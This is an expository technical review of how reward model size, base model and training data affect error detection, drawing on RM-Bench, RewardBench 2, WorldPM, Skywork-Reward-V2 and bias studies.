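### How NVIDIA trained the 340B model

Several factors besides size could explain why style affects Nemotron's scores relatively little. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company gave its base model a score head that rates each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of these five ratings.

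*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a small dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each, of which the researchers used 95% for training. The second version of Skywork's preference data, by comparison, has about 77,000 pairs. At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 answer from 0 to 4 on each of the five qualities, and the researchers discarded about half of all the ratings during quality control. They trained the model to predict the ratings directly, using squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss.

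In these ratings, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.08 with the number of characters in the answer. The data therefore gives a model of any size little evidence that longer answers are better. Separate ratings for verbosity may also help, since the model can reflect length in its verbosity score instead of its helpfulness score. NVIDIA reports that this kind of model is better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length.

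The scoring formula may also explain part of Nemotron's resistance to long wrong answers. For their own tests on RewardBench, Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on that benchmark. In the 340B model, correctness got a weight of 0.74 and verbosity a weight of −0.33, so the formula subtracts points for wordiness. If Liu and colleagues used the same weights on RM-Bench, part of the resistance they measured comes from a penalty that people chose. They don't give their weights, and their brief description of the scoring, an "element-wise comparison" of the output numbers, doesn't make clear whether they used the same ones.

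Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which let Liu and colleagues examine error detection more directly. They took right and wrong answers in short and detailed versions and plotted each one by its two scores. If the model separated the two qualities properly, right answers would score higher on correctness at either length, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity whether or not they were right. Correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

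The plot makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is because it pools answers to many different prompts. A right answer to a hard question can score below a wrong answer to an easy one even if the model ranks the answers to each question correctly. Still, a Normal accuracy of 60% in both mathematics and code is consistent with the model often failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can output a score called "correctness" without being able to check a derivation.

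The coding result is a little surprising given this training. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no expertise in programming, so the researchers filtered out prompts that contained code. Nemotron's ability to detect bugs must therefore come mostly from its base model, which NVIDIA trained on 9 trillion tokens, 15% of them source code. If its small lead in code is real, knowledge from a large base model would have carried over to the reward model even though nobody trained the reward model to use it.

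### Later and newer models

Nemotron-340B-Reward is now old, and smaller models soon overtook it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports RM-Bench scores for several of them. The table adds c and s, calculated as above.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (c) | Style (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
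| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 27 billion | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

None of these models improved on Nemotron-340B in Hard accuracy. Both 70B models have about a fifth of its parameters but are clearly better at telling right from wrong, as measured by Normal accuracy or by c. They are also about twice as susceptible to style, which cancels the gain when the wrong answer is the longer one, so Hard accuracy alone does not show the improvement.

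The same team's own models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The best of those trained on their standard data reached 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, after training on 26 million preference pairs. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still described this series as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

Researchers also continue to use the benchmark for new reward models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026), for example, follows the common practice of averaging each domain's accuracy over the difficulty levels. This averaging made Nemotron and Skywork's first 8B model look nearly identical, because one model's advantage on Hard cancels the other's on Easy.

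Size looks more useful on RewardBench 2. In June 2025 Malik and colleagues published scores for leading models, including 17 scalar reward models with 8, 27 or 70 billion parameters. Averaging their scores by size on the two subsets closest to subtle errors gives a steady rise:

| Parameters | Number of models | Mean Factuality accuracy | Mean Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 10 | 70.3% | 61.7% |
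| 27 billion | 4 | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| 70 billion | 3 | 78.7% | 69.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Most of the improvement comes between 8 and 27 billion parameters, and going from 27 to 70 billion adds only one to three points. This is the best evidence that size helps in any of the rankings of released models, but the 17 models are a small sample and aren't independent. All four 27B models build on Google's Gemma 2, and Malik and colleagues trained six of the 17 themselves, including two of the three 70B models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem on the original RewardBench, where 16 of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The list also includes only models that did well, so a poor 70B model would be left out and wouldn't lower its group's average.

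### When reruns disagree

Two papers can report quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported a Hard accuracy of 50.7% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 62.8%. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the two scores are 50.2% and 56.9%. Normal accuracy differs less between the papers, at 71.6% and 74.2% for the first model and 72.2% and 73.2% for the second.

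Two changes to the benchmark can explain at most 4 points of the 12-point difference. First, the chat set was apparently cut from 183 prompts to 129. InternLM2-20B originally got 130 of the 549 Hard chat comparisons right. Even if the cut removed only comparisons that the model got wrong, its chat score would have risen by ten points and its four-domain average by about 2.5. Second, the 2024 safety scores weight harmful and harmless requests equally, whereas the official scoring code, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe it, weights them by the number of prompts. That would add another 1.5 points to the average. The rest of the difference might come from how the software formatted the conversations or rounded its numbers, but that is a guess.

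Such differences are large enough to reverse a comparison between sizes. Nemotron-340B beats InternLM2-20B by 5.4 points on Hard in the 2024 figures but loses by 6.7 in the 2025 figures. Only InternLM2's score changed, while Nemotron's scores are the same to the decimal in both papers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues probably copied them instead of running a 340-billion-parameter model again. If so, the 2025 comparison uses an old run of Nemotron and a new run of InternLM2.

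Different versions of a model can also be mistaken for the same model. The later results include a Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with an Easy accuracy of 70.5%, against 89.0% in 2024, but this is version 0.2, a different model. The calculation above also fails for this version. Its Easy accuracy and its Hard accuracy of 49.3% are both lower than its Normal accuracy of 74.2%, and no single style preference can produce that pattern. The formula gives it a c of 0.26, which is far too low for a model that does so well when style is equal.

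### What differs besides size

Even if scores were perfectly reproducible, the main problem would still be that released models rarely differ only in size. Nemotron-340B and Skywork's 8B model also differ in base model, preference data, training objective and how they produce a score. Any of these differences could hide a benefit from size or create the appearance of one. Among the top 20 models on RM-Bench in 2024, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 62.7% and 70.1%, a wider spread than the gap between Nemotron and either 70B Tulu model.

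Parameter count is also an unreliable way to compare the knowledge of base models from different developers. NVIDIA's 340B base model scored 81.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The 70B model in Meta's Llama 3 series scored 79.5%, and Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B scored 84.2%. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, two thirds more than NVIDIA used. The 340B model had little extra knowledge, so it was not a very good test of the idea that larger reward models catch more errors because they have more knowledge.

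Wang, Dong and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by training two base models on the same dataset, HelpSteer2. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench and Nemotron 340B scored 92.0%, with a larger gap on Chat Hard (80.3% against 87.1%). However, the base models differ in developer and pretraining as well as size. When the researchers trained the 70B model on three other preference datasets instead, it scored between 66.1% and 79.1%. Changing the data therefore affected the score several times more than switching to a different base model about five times as large. But RewardBench has few subtle errors, and the researchers had tuned the weights of their own HelpSteer2 models on it.

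The 2024 RM-Bench results include four pairs of models that appear, from their names, to share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The table shows each model's Normal accuracy averaged over chat, mathematics and code.

| Series | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 47.9% (13 billion) | 59.8% (70 billion) | +11.9 |
| Tulu 2.5, preference mix | 55.9% (13 billion) | 58.1% (70 billion) | +2.2 |
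| SteerLM | 53.4% (13 billion) | 54.4% (70 billion) | +1.0 |
| InternLM2 | 64.7% (7 billion) | 66.1% (20 billion) | +1.4 |

The larger model scores higher in all four pairs, but three of the four gains are within the margin of error. If size made no difference and the pairs were independent, the larger model would still score higher in every pair one time in 16. The fourth gain is large, but it is hard to attribute to size alone because the smaller model in that pair scored below chance. Liu and colleagues also noticed that this smaller model strongly prefers code without explanation, so its low score may be due more to a fault in that model than to its having only 13 billion parameters.

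## Experiments that change only the size of the reward model

Researchers can isolate the effect of size by training reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs, with the same objective and base models from one family. In an early experiment of this kind, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Doubling a model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1 points.

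The gain per doubling also allows comparisons between experiments that cover different ranges of sizes. If a model with N₁ parameters has accuracy a₁ and one with N₂ parameters has accuracy a₂, then

gain per doubling = (a₂ − a₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes 6.3 doublings, so a gain of 1.8 points per doubling adds up to about 11 points. But two summaries can differ in coverage, length and wording as well as accuracy, so this gain reflects much more than error detection. Noisy labels probably reduce the measured gain.

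Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that models trained to rank answers often benefit more from size than models trained to imitate good answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then studied the effects of size and data. They used conversations in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies or, in safety tests, the more harmful one. They warn that trends with scale can be irregular on some data, such as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. These early experiments all measure general preferences, so they don't show whether larger models catch more mistakes.

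### Three sizes trained on 15 million forum pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of error separately. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and labelled the answer with more net votes in each pair as chosen. They trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, for one pass through these pairs. Throughout training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets.

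| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors and off-topic answers (3 sets) | Loss falls on all | Loss falls on all | Loss falls on all |
| Mathematics, code, knowledge and checkable instructions (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Weak fall on two, rise on some harder ones | Loss falls on all |
| Subjective preference (3 sets) | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

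On the planted errors in OffsetBias, LLMBar and the chat part of RM-Bench, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut it by a roughly constant proportion. Larger models also did better. However, only the RM-Bench set consists entirely of answers with false facts inserted. The other two include many fluent answers that miss the question.

A reward model's loss can fall without the model ranking more pairs correctly. If it scores the better response 2 points above the worse one, its loss is 0.127. Widening that gap to 4 lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing accuracy. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, widening the gap from 1 to 2 raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. The 7B model's rising loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, could therefore mean that it made the same mistakes with more confidence. On planted errors, however, the model did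 rank more pairs correctly, with accuracy reaching about 90% on RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias.

Wang, Lin and colleagues call the pattern on the objective tests emergent because only the largest model improved on all six. But the 72B model has ten times as many parameters as the 7B one, and the experiment included no size in between, so it can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. They also used the same learning rate at every size, which may not have suited every size equally well. The results do show that size affects how much a reward model gains from more data. From the same 15 million pairs, the 72B model learned something about checking code and science answers that the 1.5B model didn't.

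### Larger models rely less on length

The missing trend on subjective tests is partly due to style. Wang, Lin and colleagues recorded which answer in each validation pair was longer and which one the model scored higher, then calculated the phi coefficient between the two. The coefficient is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the model always scores the longer answer higher. It tended to fall with larger models and more training data, but it stayed above the coefficient for the forum's votes, so even the largest model relied on length more than the voters did.

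The order in which the models learned helps explain this. They first learned the easy rule of preferring the longer answer, and most of their later improvement was on the exceptions. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the longer answer was better, but only 57% where the shorter one was. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the amount of training.

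If the people or models who labelled a test favour long answers, a larger reward model can score lower because it is less biased toward length. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each label from the score gap and four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. After this adjustment, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B model on subjective tests, though it remained slightly behind on labels from GPT-4.

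### The same preference pairs at 7 and 72 billion parameters

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data. Of the experiments in their paper, these come closest to testing how scale alone affects accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 7B model, then the 72B model.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
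| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench chat | 78.3 → 81.0 | 80.2 → 80.2 | 82.2 → 85.7 |
| RM-Bench code | 57.7 → 60.8 | 59.2 → 67.3 | 65.4 → 72.2 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 70.7 → 72.8 | 72.1 → 73.7 | 76.6 → 87.8 |
| PPE Correctness, MATH | 71.0 → 69.9 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 79.0 → 79.4 |
| PPE Correctness, MMLU-Pro | 63.6 → 70.2 | 65.6 → 72.4 | 68.0 → 79.0 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters takes 3.4 doublings. On RM-Bench code, each doubling added an average of 0.9 points with 7,000 training pairs, 2.4 with 100,000 and 2.0 with 800,000. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, though the consistent direction makes a real effect more likely. Size didn't make up for weak training data, since the 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs beat the 72B model trained on 7,000 by nearly five points.

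With 800,000 pairs, the larger model gained 11.3 points on the RM-Bench mathematics test but only 0.4 on the PPE Correctness one, although both take their problems from MATH. The tests use answers from different language models, so perhaps the larger model is better at spotting the particular mistakes that GPT-4o made. Whatever the reason, the RM-Bench gain alone would be weak evidence that a larger reward model checks mathematics better in general.

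The table leaves out the coding part of PPE Correctness because the adjustment for style can inflate those scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted the style weights to the test's own labels. Always preferring the shorter answer would score about 69% on that part, and the 7B models' adjusted scores were only 70% to 75%.

Training on the forum data first made size more useful when the final dataset was small. With 7,000 final pairs, the 72B model's lead on RM-Bench code grew from 3.1 to 8.3 points, and on the MATH part of PPE Correctness the model went from 1.1 points behind to 5.5 points ahead. With the larger datasets, the lead grew on MATH but shrank slightly on code. The result with 7,000 pairs fits the idea that a large base model contains useful knowledge that it doesn't learn to apply from a few thousand preference pairs.

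### Sizes up to 8 billion parameters

The Skywork-Reward-V2 series covers smaller sizes in more detail. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained all seven standard models on the same 26 million filtered pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the models' RM-Bench scores, with content (c) and style (s) calculated as for the released models.

| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (c) | Style (s) |
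| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |

In the Qwen3 models, Hard accuracy rose by 15.3 points between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. If s had stayed at 0.59 while c rose as it did, Hard accuracy would have reached Φ(0.96 − 0.59), or about 64%. Better error detection therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain from size, and weaker style bias for the rest. In the comparison between Nemotron-340B and Skywork's first 8B model, by contrast, weaker style bias explained the whole difference on Hard.

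In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, apparently on the same pairs of programs at every size. In each of the main pairs, one program passed all its unit tests and the other failed at least one. After this training, Normal accuracy rose with model size from 83.2% to 86.5% to 87.9%, and Hard accuracy from 61.5% to 69.2% to 71.8%. These results aren't independent confirmation, because each CodeScaler model started from the Skywork model of the same size.

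| Series | Step in parameters | Normal, points per doubling | Hard, points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| | 1.7 to 4 billion | +1.1 | +6.6 |
| | 4 to 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 1 to 3 billion | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| | 3 to 8 billion | +7.7 | +13.2 |
| CodeScaler | 1.7 to 4 billion | +2.7 | +6.2 |
| | 4 to 8 billion | +1.4 | +2.6 |

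In the Qwen3 models, the gain on Normal shrank to about one point per doubling beyond 1.7 billion parameters. The next increase in size mostly reduced style bias, which is why Hard rose by 8.2 points while Normal rose by 1.3. The final one-point rise on Normal could be luck, since two training runs that differ only in random seed can easily be a point apart.

On Normal, each doubling in size removed about 17% of the remaining errors between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and about 6% after that. The slowdown is therefore not just the shrinking of percentage-point gains that must happen as scores approach 100%. The models also hadn't reached the limit of the test, because the Llama 3.1 8B model scored 95.0% on the same questions.

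That Llama model also makes the second series hard to interpret. The Llama and Qwen3 models score almost the same at 3 and 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion the Llama model leads by 9.3 points on Normal and 16.4 on Hard, more than the Qwen3 series gained over its whole range of sizes. Parameter count can't explain a difference between two 8B models. The Llama series also switches from version 3.2 to version 3.1 of the base model at this point. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for a preliminary reward model while assembling the data, so the final pairs may suit it unusually well, but this is a guess.

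The exact gains on Hard are also uncertain. When Zhu and colleagues retested three of the Qwen3 Skywork models, they got Hard scores 3 to 5 points lower than the published ones, while Normal scores agreed to within about a point. From 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the gain on Hard is 5.6 points per doubling in the retest and 4.7 in the published scores.

### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Malik and colleagues trained three pairs of reward models for RewardBench 2. Each pair has an 8B and a 70B model that use the same preference data and the same type of base model. Two pairs start from Tulu 3 SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained to follow instructions, and the third starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Each cell gives the 8B score and then the 70B score.

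| Base model and preference data | Factuality | Math | Precise instruction following | Focus | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data | 74.3 → 79.6 | 62.3 → 65.6 | 35.6 → 32.5 | 71.3 → 63.2 | 56.1 → 73.1 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 73.3 → 80.8 | 57.9 → 67.8 | 38.8 → 36.9 | 88.9 → 77.8 | 60.6 → 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 74.3 → 81.3 | 61.7 → 69.9 | 44.4 → 41.9 | 90.7 → 86.5 | 76.4 → 88.3 |

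The 70B model scores higher on Factuality and Math in all three pairs, by an average of 6.6 and 7.1 points respectively, or 2.1 and 2.3 points per doubling of parameter count. These gains required much more compute. One pass through the data took 64 GPU-hours for an 8B model, while training a 70B model took 1,280.

Scores for precise instruction following fell in all three pairs, but by only five, three and four of the subset's 160 prompts. This is weak evidence that size does harm, though it shows no benefit. The fall in Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, is stronger evidence because it ranges from 4 to 11 points on 495 prompts.

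The overall average does not show these differences. It rose by 2.7 to 4.0 points, and in each pair at least 60% of the rise came from Ties, which measures whether a model treats equally good answers equally.

The comparison may also underestimate the benefit of size. For each combination of base model and data, Malik and colleagues published only the best run. They trained about 120 reward models at 8B and five at 70B, so the published 8B results are more likely to reflect good settings or a lucky seed.

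### Factual errors and mathematical errors

Larger language models recall more facts, as Smith and colleagues found with scholarly references. If larger reward models benefit mainly from this knowledge, they should improve more at catching false facts than at catching faulty reasoning. Several of these experiments can test this. The table gives the gain per doubling of model size on the test sets closest to each kind of error, averaged where an experiment had several datasets or pairs of models.

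| Experiment and test | Parameters | Factual knowledge | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, on RewardBench 2 | 0.6 to 8 billion | +5.8 | +1.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, on JudgeBench | 0.6 to 8 billion | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, on RewardBench 2 | 1 to 8 billion | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| WorldPM's models without forum data, on PPE Correctness | 7 to 72 billion | +2.4 | 0.0 |
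| WorldPM's models without forum data, on RM-Bench | 7 to 72 billion | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, on RewardBench 2 | 8 to 70 billion | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Four of the six rows fit the prediction. The contrast is especially clear in the Qwen3 models, whose Factuality score on RewardBench 2 rose from 58.2% to 79.8% while their Math score rose only from 71.6% to 77.0%. On JudgeBench, their four mathematics scores correspond to 46, 47, 45 and 46 correct answers out of 56, so the largest model did no better than the smallest despite having 13 times as many parameters.

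The other two rows don't fit, although one of them depends heavily on RM-Bench's small chat set and on the unexplained 11-point gain in mathematics. The categories also overlap. MMLU-Pro, which supplies the knowledge questions for PPE Correctness, includes problems that need calculation, and solving a mathematics problem requires knowing facts and methods. So the evidence suggests that size helps mostly through knowledge, but it doesn't show that size fails to help with mathematics.

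The gains on Factuality are also smaller among the larger models. The Qwen3 models gain 5.1 points per doubling up to 1.7 billion parameters, 9.3 from 1.7 to 4 billion, and 2.5 from 4 to 8 billion. The 2.1 points that Malik and colleagues found between 8 and 70 billion continue this pattern, though their models used different data. Much of the benefit of size for catching false statements therefore seems to come by about 4 billion parameters, and each doubling after that brings a modest improvement.

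### Biases that persist at 8 billion parameters

Even when a larger reward model has learned the right answer, it can score a wrong one higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for biases that can cause this in five reward models, including the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models from Skywork-Reward-V2.

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, the researchers first found questions that each reward model could answer correctly. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model still preferred the right answer. To test calibration, they labelled the right answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the model preferred more confident labels on the questions it had ranked correctly. They also measured how much scores depended on whether an answer resembled a particular language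 model's writing.

| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 43.1% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Agreement with a user's right suggestion | 84.0% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Average correlation with a language model's style, ignoring sign | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 |

All four measures improve with size, and agreement with wrong suggestions falls by almost half. But even the 8B model agreed with the user's mistake nearly a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain those failures. Other differences between models can matter more than size here too. The Allen Institute's 8B reward model, which was built on Llama and trained on different data, agreed with wrong suggestions 58.3% of the time, more often than the 0.6B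 Qwen3 model.

Fein and colleagues also found several biases in all five models. Every model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such an opening to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also depended on where an answer appeared in a list.

Length still mattered too. The researchers compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with two correct versions, one of about 170 words and one of about 480, and several newer models were more likely to reject the correct solution when it was long. Weakening a model's preference for long answers raises Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, but it can also create a preference for short answers that causes other mistakes.

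The preference for longer answers persists in code. The failing programs that CodeScaler ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the task was to count the swaps needed to move all black balls to the right of a row and all white balls to the left. A short correct program scored 3.97, while a program more than twice as long scored 7.53 even though it went through the row in the opposite direction and so solved the reverse problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the correct program a 2.8% chance of being better.

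### What else changes with the number of parameters

The experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, and in the Qwen3 part of Skywork-Reward-V2 come closest to isolating size, because they change only the size of the model and keep the preference data and objective the same. CodeScaler adds a second round of training to models that already differ, and the Llama part of Skywork-Reward-V2 also changes the version of the base model. Malik and colleagues used the same data for both models in each pair, but chose them from unequal numbers of runs.

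Even within one family, a larger base model predicts text more accurately and has learned more before reward training begins. Someone choosing between a small and a large reward model can count this as a benefit of size, but it means that none of these experiments can separate the effect of having more parameters during reward training from that of starting with a more capable language model. Developers may also train their small models on the output of larger ones, which would make the small models unusually good and the benefit of size look smaller.

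Comparisons at a fixed size show how much the base model can matter. Malik and colleagues used the same combined data to train reward models from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the original base model and the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The reward model built on the Instruct version averaged 7.9 points higher on RewardBench 2, more than twice the gain from moving from the 8B to the 70B Instruct model. The advantage was much smaller on the two subsets closest to subtle errors, at 2.3 points on Factuality and 0.5 on Math. The choice of model family made more difference on Math. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with the same data scored 71.6%, ahead of both 70B models trained on that data, which scored 67.8% and 69.9%.

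## Experiments that change the training data and keep the size fixed

Before training WorldPM's models of three sizes, Wang, Lin and colleagues had to choose a source of preference pairs. They trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, each on 800,000 vote-labelled pairs from a different website: Stack Exchange, the discussion site Reddit, or the general question-and-answer site Quora.

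| Source of the pairs | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.9% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 60.7% | 59.4% |

On RM-Bench, the choice of training website changed the score by about 12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the largest gain the same team got in any RM-Bench domain by scaling from 7 to 72 billion parameters on fixed data. On PPE Correctness, the gap is only 3 to 4 points, so the RM-Bench figure probably overstates how much better the Stack Exchange model is at catching errors in general. The team left out RM-Bench's style variations in this comparison, so these RM-Bench scores don't match the official ones.

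Training on the mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on all of Stack Exchange, although only part of each test is mathematics. Users of a mathematics board presumably vote mostly on whether an answer is right, while Reddit users also upvote jokes and popular opinions. If so, a model can learn from one subject to give correctness more weight in others.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues made a broader comparison for *Skywork-Reward-V2* by training a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. Their RM-Bench scores ranged from 51.6% to 73.5%. Two of the datasets contain votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous language models. The models trained on these votes were the best at predicting human preferences (67.1% and 69.4% on a test built from the same site), but they scored only 55.6% and 58.4% on RM-Bench. Evidently a reward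 model can learn what people like without learning much about which answer is right. A model trained on all the datasets together scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, below several of the models trained on a single dataset.

### How the Skywork team curated 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues blamed narrow coverage, synthetic labels and poor quality control for these results. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to correct or remove the bad pairs in two stages.

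The first stage began with about 80,000 pairs and grew to roughly a million over eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then checked a portion of the pairs. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult language models on other tasks too, but the final judgment had to be their own. Each round then had three steps:

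- The team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had verified.
- For each verified pair, they searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, looking hardest where the reward model had done badly. If the model gave the right ranking a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight new pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair ranked correctly with 90% confidence brought in only one.
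- Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, after seeing similar pairs with human labels as examples.

Fewer than 20 annotators took part over about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they would have produced roughly 100,000 labels.

The second stage used no new human labels. Language models judged a pair again, with human-labelled examples as before, only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with the pair's existing label. The team also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. A pair passed this filter only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language models. About 26 million pairs remained.

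To check the filters, the team asked people to judge samples of the results. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of those they reversed. When the team used Skywork's first 8B reward model as the filter instead, the figures were 69% and 57%.

### What the curation added

The team tested the parts of this process on an early, 16-million-pair version of the data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the original seed data. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score, with the largest gain in the second stage, which added the most data.

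After training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set, an 8B model already had a higher average score on six benchmarks than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model. That figure counts only the pairs the model itself had trained on by then. Choosing and labelling them had required months of human work, many large language models, and other reward models that were trained on more data.

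In the first round, labels from language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which is within the noise. Showing those models similar pairs with human labels added another 0.9 points. What the human annotators had to work with mattered even more:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
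| The same, plus the notes from language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be luck, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. The larger gain also makes sense for subtle errors, since an annotator who doesn't already know the difference between superposition and entanglement can look it up.

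Label quality affects how far apart a reward model learns to score two answers. Suppose that a share e of the labels on some kind of pair is wrong and the model can't tell which ones. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the score gap is

r⁺ − r⁻ = log((1 − e) / e)

For objective questions, labels from language models alone agreed with the verified human labels 75% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when the models were given retrieved human examples, while people without tools reached 81%. If every disagreement is a mistake, the best gap between the two responses' scores is 1.1 with labels from models alone and 2.6 with labels from models given examples. Early in training, when the two scores are still equal, wrong labels reduce the push in the right direction to 1 − 2e of its full strength, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That leaves 50% for models alone and 86%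 for models given examples. These figures make the labels produced with examples look somewhat better than they are, because the verified labels came from the same annotation process.

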